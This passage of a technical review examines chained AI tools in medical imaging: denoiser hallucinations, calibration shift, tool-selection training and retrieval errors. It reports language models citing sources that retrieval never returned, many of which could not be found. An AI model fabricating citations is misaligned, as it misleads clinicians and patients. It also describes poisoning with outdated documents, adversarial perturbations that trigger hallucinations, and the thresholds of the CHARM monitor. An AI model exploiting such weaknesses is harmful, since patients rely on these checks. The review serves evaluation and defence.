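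Across all tasks and models, restoration increased the median bias by sex by 24%. This relative increase was from a low level, as the average gap between the sexes in the classification tasks was 0.05 on the original images. On the X-rays, 8 of the 36 combinations of finding and restoration model showed a significant change by sex, and all 8 were increases. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 36 tests. For age, 12 combinations changed significantly, but only 4 of them for the worse. Some changes by sex and age reached five percentage points in sensitivity or specificity, which would affect many patients in a large screening programme.

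Most of the bias was already present in the diagnostic models. Penalising bias when fine-tuning the restoration models reduced the median increase in sex bias from 24% to 7.6%, but Wohlrapp and colleagues advise developers to correct the diagnostic models first.

### How researchers measure invented structure

Researchers often call invented structure a hallucination, but they disagree about what the word covers. Xia and colleagues restrict it to realistic abnormalities that the AI has added, and treat an erased lesion as an ordinary error. Kc and colleagues include both additions and removals. Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be impactful or benign for the task. They add that a benign error can become impactful if someone later uses the image for another decision. Chains carry this risk because each model's output becomes another model's input.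 Added and erased spots are equally relevant to the nodule detector, so the definition that includes both is more useful here.

Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, developed a method called scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC). It compares a restored image with a reference image patch by patch, so that a large, well-restored area cannot mask a small false one. Each patch is a sum of patterns that range from coarse to fine, and each degree of fineness corresponds to a ring q in the patch's Fourier transform. For two patches with transforms F₁ and F₂, the correlation in that ring is

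FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

where the sums cover all points in the ring and the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. The correlation is normally high for coarse patterns and falls for fine ones, where noise dominates. The software finds the fineness at which it drops below a set level, 0.5 for CT. If this happens too early, the two patches already differ in medium-sized structures, and the software flags the restored one.

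To decide what counts as too early, the team consulted a medical officer and marked false structures in five CT slices. They first set the limit just high enough to flag all of these, then relaxed it slightly. They tested two GANs trained to sharpen smooth CT images, using both smooth images and sharper ones of an unfamiliar kind, and compared the GANs with simple interpolation.

| Method | PSNR, smooth images | Patches flagged | PSNR, sharper images | Patches flagged |
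|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 33.85 dB | 36.8% | 32.86 dB | 39.0% |
| First GAN | 36.74 dB | 3.7% | 33.72 dB | 6.5% |
| Second GAN | 39.93 dB | 4.2% | 36.05 dB | 7.5% |

The second GAN had the better PSNR on both sets but also more flagged patches. Both models produced more flags on the unfamiliar images, as one would expect if they fill gaps from their training data. Interpolation had by far the most flags because it leaves out fine detail. The method also counts this as a mismatch, so a flag doesn't always mean a model has invented something.

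The method misses some false structures and flags some correct patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may explain the second GAN's higher rate. All the CT test images came from one patient, as did the five slices used for tuning. The team expects the method to work on denoised scans but warns that leftover noise could interfere with it, so it may need further tuning.

A different measure, the hallucination index, compares the overall distribution of pixel values in the restored image with that of a reference image to which the software has added a matching amount of noise. Xia and colleagues found that a lower index went with fewer false structures in two denoised PET scans. On MRI, however, Kc and colleagues obtained a lower index for images restored from a third of the measurements (0.230) than for images reconstructed from nearly all of them (0.264), even though the restored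 images contained visible false structures. The results probably differ because the calculations covered different amounts of the image. Xia and colleagues recommend calculating the index on small regions, because a local error may not show up in a score for the whole image. They also note that nobody has established which value would be clinically unacceptable.

Like PSNR, both measures need a reference scan, so a hospital can use them to choose a denoiser but not to check its output during a run. Xia and colleagues also propose detectors trained on images in which experts have marked the hallucinations, though these would first require a shared collection of such images. Sereda and Jha took another approach, testing with lesion-free patches, and found no clear increase in lesion-like signals after denoising, but this result covers only the type of lesion they tested.

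Good results on ordinary test images also don't guarantee stability. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) found that tiny changes to the input can make MRI reconstruction models add false detail, and that PSNR and similar scores do not reliably reveal it.

### Measuring before and after each repair

If a denoiser can do harm, an agent should run it only when the scan needs it and should be able to undo the result. Sefercioglu, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Before You Repair*, built an agent on this principle. It is called Dx-Rx, after the medical abbreviations for diagnosis and prescription, and it repairs three-dimensional brain MRI scans with an unknown mix of faults. Unlike A-IDE and AgentCT, Dx-Rx has a separate measuring tool for each of five artefacts:

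- random noise
- spikes, which are isolated false signals in the raw data
- ghosting, in which faint copies of the head appear beside it
- a bias field, which is a gradual change in brightness across the image
- motion of the head

Each measuring tool returns a verdict (present or absent), a value, a confidence, a reason and a picture of the evidence. Four repair tools correct everything except motion. If motion exceeds a set limit, the agent is instructed to recommend a new scan.

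The agent starts with the unrepaired volume, version 0. The controller can look at slices, call a measuring tool or order a repair. Every repair tool measures the artefact it targets before and after the repair, and returns the new version and the new measurement. The software keeps all versions, so the controller can compare any two or go back to an earlier one and try the repairs in a different order. The controller ends the run by choosing a version and writing a report.

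Sefercioglu and colleagues tested the agent on 148 volumes to which they had added up to five artefacts. They scored it by the share of error removed, 1 − ‖y − r‖ / ‖x − r‖, where x is the damaged volume, y the repaired one and r the clean one. Since no tool can repair motion, r keeps any motion they had added. They calculated the score on the 138 volumes with something to repair and counted worsened volumes among all 148.

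| Method | Error removed | Volumes made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Every repair on every scan | 52.1% | 11 |
| Fixed rules: repair only what the tools detect | 62.3% | 0 |
| Dx-Rx with GPT-6.1 Terra | 64.5% | 0 |
| The same tools, given the true artefacts | 64.6% | 0 |

The smaller models tested without measurements did far worse when they had to name all the repairs after seeing the images once. The best of the three removed 19.7% of the error. With the full agent, none of the five models tested made any volume worse.

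Most of the benefit, however, doesn't require an agent. The fixed rules use the same measuring tools in a set order and came within about two percentage points of Dx-Rx. With every model, the agent's result matched the rules' result on at least 112 of the 138 volumes. Measurements and repeated checking were also partial substitutes for each other. Three models that received the measurements but had only one attempt removed 60.0 to 61.7% of the error. The same models removed 59.3 to 62.0% when they could look, compare and undo but did not receive the measurements.

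The agent's freedom matters mainly when one repair interferes with another. In one volume with both a spike and ghosting, the agent repaired the spike first, as the fixed order does, but the ghosting remained after two more attempts. The agent then returned to the original volume and removed the ghosting before the spike, which eliminated 96.5% of the error, compared with 47.7% for the fixed order. The agent repaired ghosting before the spike in 18 test runs. It did better in 16 of these than the fixed order did when told which artefacts were present, and it never did worse.

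The software also compares each final report with the run log. It checks whether the listed repairs match the history of the chosen version, whether every number in the text came from a tool, and whether the written findings agree with the agent's yes-or-no answers. The share of reports that passed all three checks ranged from 87.2% for Qwen 3.8-27B to 99.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A report that passes matches the log, but the log may itself be wrong. Sonnet had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of correct diagnoses, 89.7%.

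Dx-Rx protects a scan from unnecessary and badly ordered repairs, but like AgentCT's second check, it may not detect that a necessary repair has removed a small lesion. The score for error removed is an average over the whole brain, so like PSNR, it can miss such a small change. Sefercioglu and colleagues did not run a diagnostic model on the repaired scans, and they simulated all the artefacts, though at strengths matched to real scans and published clinical grades. For the chest CT chain, a developer would need to add a test with small nodules, for example by inserting artificial ones into development scans and counting how many the detector still finds after denoising.

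### Keeping the original beside the enhanced image

Keeping every version only helps if a later step uses the earlier ones. *AnomalyAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in an agent that looks for defects and abnormalities in industrial and medical images. One role in the agent can request denoising, deblurring, higher resolution, magnification or a change in brightness. Another role receives both the raw and enhanced images and decides whether the image is normal. Zhang and colleagues describe the higher-resolution tool's output as an additional observation for verification, not a replacement for the original.

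Their experiments don't isolate the benefit of keeping both images, but they do show that enhancement doesn't always help. Adding the visual tools to a basic version of the agent raised AUROC from 67.2% to 73.4% on a set of product photographs with mostly visible damage, but lowered it from 52.8% to 51.7% on a second set, which includes logical faults such as a wrong arrangement of parts.

The better argument for the rule comes from the data-processing inequality. Since I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X), a reader with both scans has all the information in the raw one, but a reader with only the denoised scan may have less. Radiologists already work this way with conventional software. Granstedt and colleagues note that a radiologist who suspects smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn the smoothing off.

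Keeping the original scan helps only if some component of the agent can use it. A text-only controller can't read the image, and most detectors accept one scan at a time. In the chest CT example, the software could run the nodule detector on both versions and return both scores. A nodule that appears only in the denoised scan could be real and hidden by noise in the original, or the denoiser could have created it. One that appears only in the original could be noise, or a real nodule that the denoiser removed. The controller can't distinguish these cases from the two scores, especially if the detector was trained only on clean images and is unreliable on noisy ones. But it can use the scores to detect that the finding depends on the denoising, and the radiologist can then look at that spot in both images.

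## When diagnostic models are wrong or disagree

Even if the controller picks the right denoiser and detector, the detector can still be wrong about a particular patient. To judge the detector's answer, the controller has little more than the detector's average score on one set of test images, its confidence score and, if the hospital has several detectors, the other detectors' answers.

### Why a good model fails on some patients

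A network can learn features specific to its training hospital instead of signs of the disease. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They then tested them on 1,835 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. AUROC fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), DenseNet dropped from 0.935 to 0.810 and ResNet from 0.914 to 0.836, so DenseNet did better than ResNet on the Stanford X-rays but worse on the Boston ones.

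Heat maps of the regions that most influenced DenseNet's output suggest a reason. The influential region was the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident, correct detections of pneumothorax and in all eight confident false alarms. Many cases in CheXpert may have occurred after a catheter was inserted on the right side, in which case the network partly learned a location. This is a hypothesis based on a few heat maps. The reversal in ranking is also uncertain, because the Stanford test set had only 202 images, of which about seven showed a pneumothorax. The drop for pleural effusion, a more common finding, is better supported.

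The scanner can also affect a model's results. Ye and colleagues note that older image-analysis software depended heavily on the scanning protocol and the reconstruction kernel, the filter that makes a CT image sharper or smoother. Learned detectors are also sensitive to the source of the images. Of the 17 chest X-ray detectors that Saha and colleagues compared, the one with the best F1 score on Open-I came seventh on VinDr-CXR. The two collections differ in patients and labels as well as equipment, so the scanner is only one possible cause of the change in rank.

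Small and rare findings are harder still. Saha and colleagues also tested six models that draw a box around a named finding. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with an expert's box by the total area the two boxes covered. The model that did best on nodules and masses averaged only 13.7% on them, compared with 71.5% on enlarged hearts. Part of the difference is geometric, because a slight shift lowers the score more for a small box than for a large one.

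A simple case can be unusual for a diagnostic model. In the Boston images, confidence scores were mostly less reliable for patients who had no findings other than the two under study. Most of the positive training cases had several diseases at once, so the simpler X-rays were less like the training data.

An earlier tool in the chain can also cause these problems by changing the image, though neither study tested this. A detector trained on raw scans may never have processed images with the smooth texture that a denoiser leaves.

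### What a confidence score means at another hospital

A score can become wrong even when the images look the same, because the disease is rarer. Suppose 20% of the scans in the training data contain a nodule and the detector is perfectly calibrated there. A score of 50% then means the image raised the odds of a nodule from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. In a screening programme where 2% of scans contain a nodule, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%. The detector still returns 50%, and its AUROC is unchanged, so measuring AUROC, the usual test, would not reveal the problem.

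Training methods can also distort scores. Developers often give rare positive cases extra weight so that the network does not ignore them, and *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) notes that this shifts the probabilities further. If each positive case counts ten times, the network learns odds ten times too high, so a true probability of 5% becomes a score of about 34%.

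Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the n predictions. It is 0 when stated confidence and accuracy match in every bin. Zhang and colleagues found no uniform change between Stanford and Boston. ResNet's ECE rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for pleural effusion but fell from 0.080 to 0.022 for pneumothorax. They attribute the improvement to the higher rate of pneumothorax in Boston, which happened to offset the network's low confidence.

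A model with a low ECE can also make confident mistakes. About 5.9% of the Boston patients had a pneumothorax. A model that gave every patient a 5.9% probability of pneumothorax would be perfectly calibrated, but it would miss every case, each time with 94.1% confidence.

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before converting it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)). Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases. Zhang and colleagues fitted T on the 202 Stanford images and got values between 0.75 and 0.82. With T = 0.75, a score of 90% becomes 95%. Applying these values to the Boston images barely changed the ECE but raised average confidence in wrong answers by 3 to 4 percentage points for both networks and both findings.

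The test shows that a correction fitted at one hospital can move scores in the wrong direction at another. The four increases are not independent findings, because any T below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong.

Other repairs work better, though not everywhere. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. The shifts they tested included new mammography scanners and a move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, both chest X-ray datasets. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set helped, at about one for every ten ordinary images. This probably works by lowering confidence in general, which would explain why it often made calibration worse on familiar data. Combining three models also improved calibration, and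 networks that started from large pretrained models did better than those trained from scratch. Adjusting the temperature for each image according to how much it differs from the training images helped with the mammograms but had little effect on the chest X-rays.

A controller that receives "nodule: 0.43" needs a record of where someone last checked the detector's calibration and on what kind of patients. Comparing scores from two detectors is riskier than interpreting one, because 0.8 from one detector may indicate a lower probability of a nodule than 0.6 from the other.

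### The gap between the best tool and the best choice

If detectors fail on different patients, choosing the right one each time could beat always using the best. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, call the possible improvement the Single-Oracle risk gap. An oracle here is an imaginary selector that knows the correct answer. If Tₖ(x) is the output of tool k on case x, y is the truth and ℓ is the loss from a wrong output, the gap for such a selector is

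Δ = minₖ E[ℓ(Tₖ(x), y)] − E[minₖ ℓ(Tₖ(x), y)]

The first term is for using one tool on all patients, and the second is for using the best tool on each patient. The gap can't be negative, since the oracle could choose the same tool for every patient. In this invented example, three detectors check each of five scans for a nodule.

| Scan | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Majority | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
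| 1 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Correct | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The best tool has an error rate of 40% and the oracle 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Tool B is worse than tool A overall, but it gets scan 4 right and tool A doesn't. Tool C adds nothing to the oracle, because tool A is also right on the only scan that tool C gets right. A majority vote does worse than tool A alone.

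An oracle that counts a case as correct whenever any tool is right can overstate what a real selector could achieve, because the selector doesn't know which answer is right. Suppose six tools each answer yes or no by tossing a coin. At least one of them is right in 1 − (1/2)⁶ = 98.4% of cases, so the oracle scores 98.4%, but nobody could use those answers to do better than chance. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) makes the same point about language models whose answers vary randomly, where this kind of oracle can score higher than is achievable by committing to one model.

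On multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, Saha and colleagues report 63.2% for the best of 13 models and 96.5% for an oracle, which is right whenever any of the models is right. They read this gap as strong evidence of specialisation. But if the questions have four options, 13 models guessing independently would give an oracle score of 97.6%. Their own selector, ToolSelect, reached 72.0%, about a quarter of the way from the best model to the oracle. Nine of the ten existing selection methods did worse than using the best model for every question, and five did worse than choosing at random.

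*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes the oracle, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, from the best selector that uses only the available information Z. That selector chooses the model most likely to be right given Z, which may still be wrong. Its accuracy is E[maxₘ E(Rₘ | Z)], where Rₘ is 1 when model m is right and 0 otherwise. On four general question sets, the oracle beat the best of eight small language models by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. The best practical selector recovered only 7.5 to 14.4% of that gap.

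Those selectors chose a model using only the question. A medical controller that has already received several tool outputs can use those too. It may also be able to examine the image, so it could in principle be right when every tool is wrong. Gan and colleagues' formal definition allows for this, because their ideal policy uses the image and the question as well as the tool outputs. But their measured oracle scores, like the table above, depend on whether at least one tool is right.

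### TEA-CXA: learning which tool to believe

In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained a controller to settle disagreements between two tools. Their agent, TEA-CXA, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images. Its tools are MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, two medical models that answer questions about an X-ray.

The training signal is simple. The controller earns 1 point if its final answer matches the correct one, plus 0.1 for a correctly formatted tool call and 0.1 for a correctly marked answer. It attempts each question several times, and the prompt tells it to trust one of the tools at random when they conflict. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the attempts with one another:

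advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the controller makes four well-formatted attempts and accepts each tool's answer twice. The two correct attempts earn 1.2 each and the other two earn 0.2, giving them advantages of +1 and −1 respectively. Training makes the choices in the correct attempts more likely. Over many questions, the controller can learn that one tool is more reliable for a certain kind of image or question. This requires correct answers for the training questions, but no labels for which tool to trust.

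Huai and colleagues tested the agent TEA-CXA on 618 multiple-choice questions, each time training on two thirds and testing on the rest. It answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, TEA-CXA chose the right answer 63.8% of the time. The figure was 57.5% for an untrained agent that used the MedRAX method with the same controller and tools, and 54.0% for a simpler agent that called both tools and combined their answers.

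The published percentages are consistent with about 174 such disagreements. Lingshu answered 22 more questions correctly than MedGemma overall, so it must have been right in about 98 of the 174. Always choosing Lingshu's answer would therefore have been right about 56% of the time, almost as often as the untrained agent. The trained agent made about 13 more correct choices than this rule, a small improvement. Its lead over the untrained agent came almost entirely from two of the three question sets. On the third, OpenI, which supplied about two thirds of the disagreements, the trained agent scored 56.3% and the untrained one 55.5%.

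By the same arithmetic, an oracle choosing between the two tools would have answered about 82.5% of all the questions correctly. TEA-CXA's improvement over Lingshu was somewhat less than a third of the improvement the oracle would have achieved.

Huai and colleagues suggest that untrained agents favour the answer with the more detailed explanation. In their example, Lingshu gave a wrong answer with a long justification, and MedGemma gave the correct answer with none. The untrained agent accepted Lingshu's answer, while TEA-CXA accepted MedGemma's. The suggestion is plausible because an untrained controller has no record of either tool's past errors and can judge only the text it receives. But this is one case, and the team did not test the effect of varying the explanations' length. A wrong result from one tool can also mislead a controller when no second tool contradicts it.

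### CSRL: learning when to overrule a majority

Gan and colleagues trained the same controller with six chest X-ray tools. Their method, Collaborative Synergy Reinforcement Learning (CSRL), also uses GRPO, but the controller has to return a probability p that the patient has a given finding. The main reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome:

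R = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if absent. When it is present, an answer of 0.8 scores 0.96 and an answer of 0.2 scores 0.36. The controller gets none of this reward unless it has obtained at least one valid tool return. The expected reward is highest when the answer p equals the true probability q, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward. TEA-CXA's reward, by contrast, doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer.

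A second reward adds 0.1 if the controller is right and the majority of the tools it has called are wrong, and subtracts 0.1 if the controller is wrong and the majority are right. In the invented example, the controller would gain this bonus by answering scan 3 or 4 correctly. Gan and colleagues argue that maximising the bonus amounts to improving on the best single tool. Their proof treats the majority's error rate as fixed, but the controller chooses which tools to call. It could in principle gain more by calling tools whose majority is often wrong and overruling them, although the larger Brier reward gives it little incentive to do so.

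The team also showed the controller more cases on which the tools disagreed, because these provide the most to learn from. Removing this sampling lowered average accuracy on three test sets by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for removing the bonus.

CSRL was trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR but not on the other four test sets. CheXzero was the best single tool on average. The majority vote counts a tie as negative.

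| Accuracy on | CheXzero | Majority vote | CSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.859 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.664 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.904 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| NIH-Google | 0.781 | 0.830 | 0.889 |
| RSNA | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Average | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.822 |

CSRL beat both alternatives on every set, though it was nearly level with the vote on VinDr-CXR. Two general-purpose models and one medical model had higher accuracy on ChestX-ray14, RSNA or both, but lower F1 scores. A vote among six tools can tie, and counting ties as positive lowered the vote's average accuracy from 0.776 to 0.709.

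The strongest argument for choosing a tool case by case is that a simpler rule, using the best tool for each disease, failed when Gan and colleagues tested it. The rule scored 0.804 on MIMIC-CXR, almost as much as CSRL, but only 0.492 on RSNA, where CSRL scored 0.772. A ranking of tools can therefore work well at the hospitals that supplied the data but fail at another.

Using more than three tools brought little extra benefit. With at most three calls, average accuracy on three test sets was 0.776, compared with 0.778 for all six, although the F1 score was lower (0.543 against 0.558). Gan and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the Brier reward produced probabilities that a radiologist could rely on.

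### What trained selection needs and what it cannot fix

Both methods need cases with known answers. CSRL's results on four unfamiliar test sets suggest that these don't all have to come from the hospital that will use the agent. But the hospital still needs some local cases to check whether the learned trust holds there, and would have to check again after replacing a scanner or updating a tool.

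Adding training images may not help if their labels are poor. When Gan and colleagues added images from ChestX-ray14, accuracy on that same dataset fell from 0.664 to 0.638. Software had extracted the dataset's labels from written reports, and the team acknowledges that some are wrong, which may explain the drop.

*EATS* (2026) describes an alternative that could avoid retraining. It stores earlier tool calls and their results so that the controller can look up similar cases before choosing a tool. However, the stored feedback includes the agent's own evaluation, so an agent that misjudged an earlier result could repeat the mistake.

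Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) object in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* that controllers learn how far to trust a tool, not how far to trust a particular output. The objection only partly applies to TEA-CXA and CSRL, whose controllers also receive the image and can learn that a tool is weak on certain kinds of case. But a tool that is usually right about one kind of case can still be wrong about a particular example, and the controller can't detect that error from the tool's past record.

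Cases like scan 5, where all the tools are wrong, are harder because the agent may see no disagreement between them. Training does little to prepare the agent for these cases, because if every attempt follows the tools to the same wrong answer, the rewards are nearly equal and the agent has little to learn from. CSRL also samples such cases less often, since they may be mislabelled or beyond the tools' ability.

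Tools with similar origins are likely to share errors. Three of CSRL's six tools are versions of the same network, DenseNet-121. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most recent work on chest X-rays relies mainly on four public datasets. Separately developed tools may therefore have learned from the same images and the same mistaken labels.

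In a chain, even unrelated detectors can fail together if they receive the same altered image. If the denoiser has removed a nodule from the chest CT, three detectors that process the denoised scan may all return a negative result, and the controller will have no conflict to resolve. This is another reason to also run a detector on the original scan.

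## How retrieval can confirm an earlier mistake

Once the detector has returned a finding, the agent in the chest CT example uses it to search for guidelines and similar cases. If the finding is false, the search brings up genuine documents about the wrong condition, so they may not reveal the mistake even though they come from outside the chain.

### From a finding to a cited sentence

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the usual design. Developers split guidelines, textbooks and papers into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The query also becomes a vector, q. The software then ranks the passages by cosine similarity,

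cos(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where d is the vector of a passage. A value near 1 usually means that the query and the passage cover the same subject. The software adds the top passages to the controller's input, and the controller writes an answer that cites them. A search for similar scans can work in the same way, with vectors computed from images or measurements.

Some agents repeat the search, such as CORA, a dermatology assistant from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). A language model plans the search, retrieves 50 candidate passages and checks whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewrites the query to find the missing information and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another model then ranks the results, and the ten best passages go to the model that writes the answer.

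Suppose the denoiser has smoothed a short stretch of blood vessel into a round spot, and the detector returns "solid nodule, 8 mm". The controller searches for how to follow up an 8 mm solid lung nodule. The top passages come from current guidelines on lung nodules, and the similar cases it retrieves are of patients who had one. The final report describes the nodule, recommends another scan and cites two guidelines. Both guidelines exist and contain that recommendation, but the patient has no nodule. A check like CORA's would probably rate the passages as sufficient, since they answer the question about nodules.

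With a fixed library, the retrieved documents D depend on the patient only through the query Q. If Y is whether the patient has a nodule, then

P(Y | Q, D) = P(Y | Q)

Ten passages that match the query therefore add no evidence that there is a nodule. A passage can still help the controller interpret the finding, for example by explaining that vessels can look like nodules, but a query about follow-up is unlikely to retrieve a passage like that.

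### How a wrong starting point steers the search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured this effect outside medicine. They generated 200 small collections of fictional documents and asked ten models a question about each, such as who had written a certain work. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Three documents in each collection supported the wrong answer, and three supported the correct one.

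The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. The suggested name appeared in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and its searches returned evidence for the correct answer in 20.5% of runs, down from 76.0%. Qwen3-Next usually still found the evidence but opened it in 25.5% of runs, down from 58.0%. GLM-5 opened the evidence about as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 21.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

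The search tool matched keywords, so a name in the query favoured documents containing that name. The models may also have deferred to the user, and they might treat a detector's output differently. Still, a medical agent has to describe a finding to look it up, so its description seems likely to steer the search in a similar way.

### Four ways retrieval can fail

A wrong query is only one of the possible failures, and each calls for a different check.

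| Failure | In the chest CT example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | The agent searches for a nodule that is really a vessel | Another look at the original scan |
| Wrong or outdated document | The agent retrieves a follow-up interval that a newer guideline has replaced | The dates between which the guidance applied |
| Right document, misread | The controller applies a rule for solid nodules to a partly solid one | A comparison of the rule's conditions with the finding |
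| Citation without support | The cited passage contains no follow-up interval | A comparison of the sentence with the passage |

*Doctor-RAG* (2026) similarly separates search, retriever and reasoning errors, but it analyses only runs already known to have failed. A hospital does not know whether a run for a new patient has failed.

Kim and colleagues measured several of these failures by having 18 medical experts examine answers by GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to 100 patients' questions and 100 exam-style cases. The software retrieved 16 passages per question. Only 22% of the passages supported any statement that a complete answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages available, and 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. Llama's figures were 28% and 43%.

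The models also cited sources that the search had not returned. These made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. The team could not find 13.3% of these sources online for GPT-4o and 77.2% for Llama.

GPT-4o's statements were true almost as often when they cited an irrelevant source (95.2%) as when they cited a relevant one (97.1%). The experts judged relevance against a reference answer, so some passages they marked irrelevant may have supported the sentences that cited them. Overall, retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors from 68% to 62%. Both models are now old, and the questions contained no deliberately false findings, so the results don't show how much a detector's mistake would add to the errors.

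Outdated documents can mislead much stronger models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but got 74 of those wrong when it was given one outdated document per question. In two open models, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's, and telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%.

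Giving the models the relevant dates helped only a little. When the prompt also included the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, if the dates were accurate. A hospital's library should therefore store an end date for each recommendation that has one. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a retrieval system for cancer guidelines that detects superseded recommendations.

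Retrieved text can also displace a correct finding. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a language model wrote assessments from a classifier's predictions and retrieved text. The classifier was right in 88 of 96 cases. Of the assessments, 94 cited retrieved sources but only 69 mentioned the true diagnosis, so the language model left out a diagnosis that the classifier had got right in at least 19 cases. These counts don't show whether the language model misread relevant documents or received documents about another disease.

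Citations affect readers too. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at CORA's answer and sources, and then keep or change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although they judged only 60.6% of the sources to support CORA's answer. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the team did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally, differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

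### CHARM: tracking an error through repeated searches

When an agent searches several times, each search can build on an earlier error. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, calls this a cascading hallucination. One stage produces a false statement, and the next uses it to reach a conclusion that is consistent with it but also false. The error then persists or grows. A check that compares each step only with the previous one can miss the error, because each step follows from the one before.

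Mishra's detection system, CHARM, divides a run into five stages: forming the query, retrieving documents, reasoning, using tools and writing the answer. A cascade can begin with a false document, a wrong inference from a correct document, manipulated text, or a tentative statement that later stages treat as certain. Three monitors run alongside the agent:

- A fact checker estimates whether the evidence retrieved at the start implies the current output.
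- A consistency tracker compares vectors of the outputs to detect a sudden change in meaning.
- A confidence monitor flags a score that is well above what the earlier stages would predict.

Each monitor returns an anomaly score from 0 to 1. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three scores in that order, CHARM calculates

p = 0.4a₁ + 0.4a₂ + 0.2a₃

and halts the run when p reaches 0.55. No monitor can trigger this alone, since the largest possible contribution from one is 0.4. CHARM can then repeat the search, return to an earlier stage, have a separate model verify the claim or refer the case to a person.

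Mishra planted errors in 1,500 GPT-4o runs, mostly on questions that require several Wikipedia passages. CHARM caught 89.4% of the errors within one stage of where they began and flagged 5.3% of clean runs. A detector that examines only the final answer caught 24.3%, and GPT-4o caught 12.8% when reviewing its own answers. If 5% of runs contained such an error, slightly more than half of CHARM's alarms would be false.

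Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. CHARM flagged 38 of 50 runs that had failed without any planted error. The other 12 went wrong only when the agent wrote the final answer. In another test, adding false passages that closely resembled the correct one lowered the catch rate from 91.2% to 84.1%.

The false nodule shows a more basic weakness in CHARM, which works only with text and cannot compare the report with the scan. Its fact checker compares later outputs with the evidence retrieved first, and also uses a summary of the top three results to guard against a single bad document. But if the query is wrong, all three results can be accurate documents about nodules, and the report will agree with them. Nothing in the text has to change meaning or become more confident, so CHARM's three scores can all stay low.

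### Planted documents and hidden instructions

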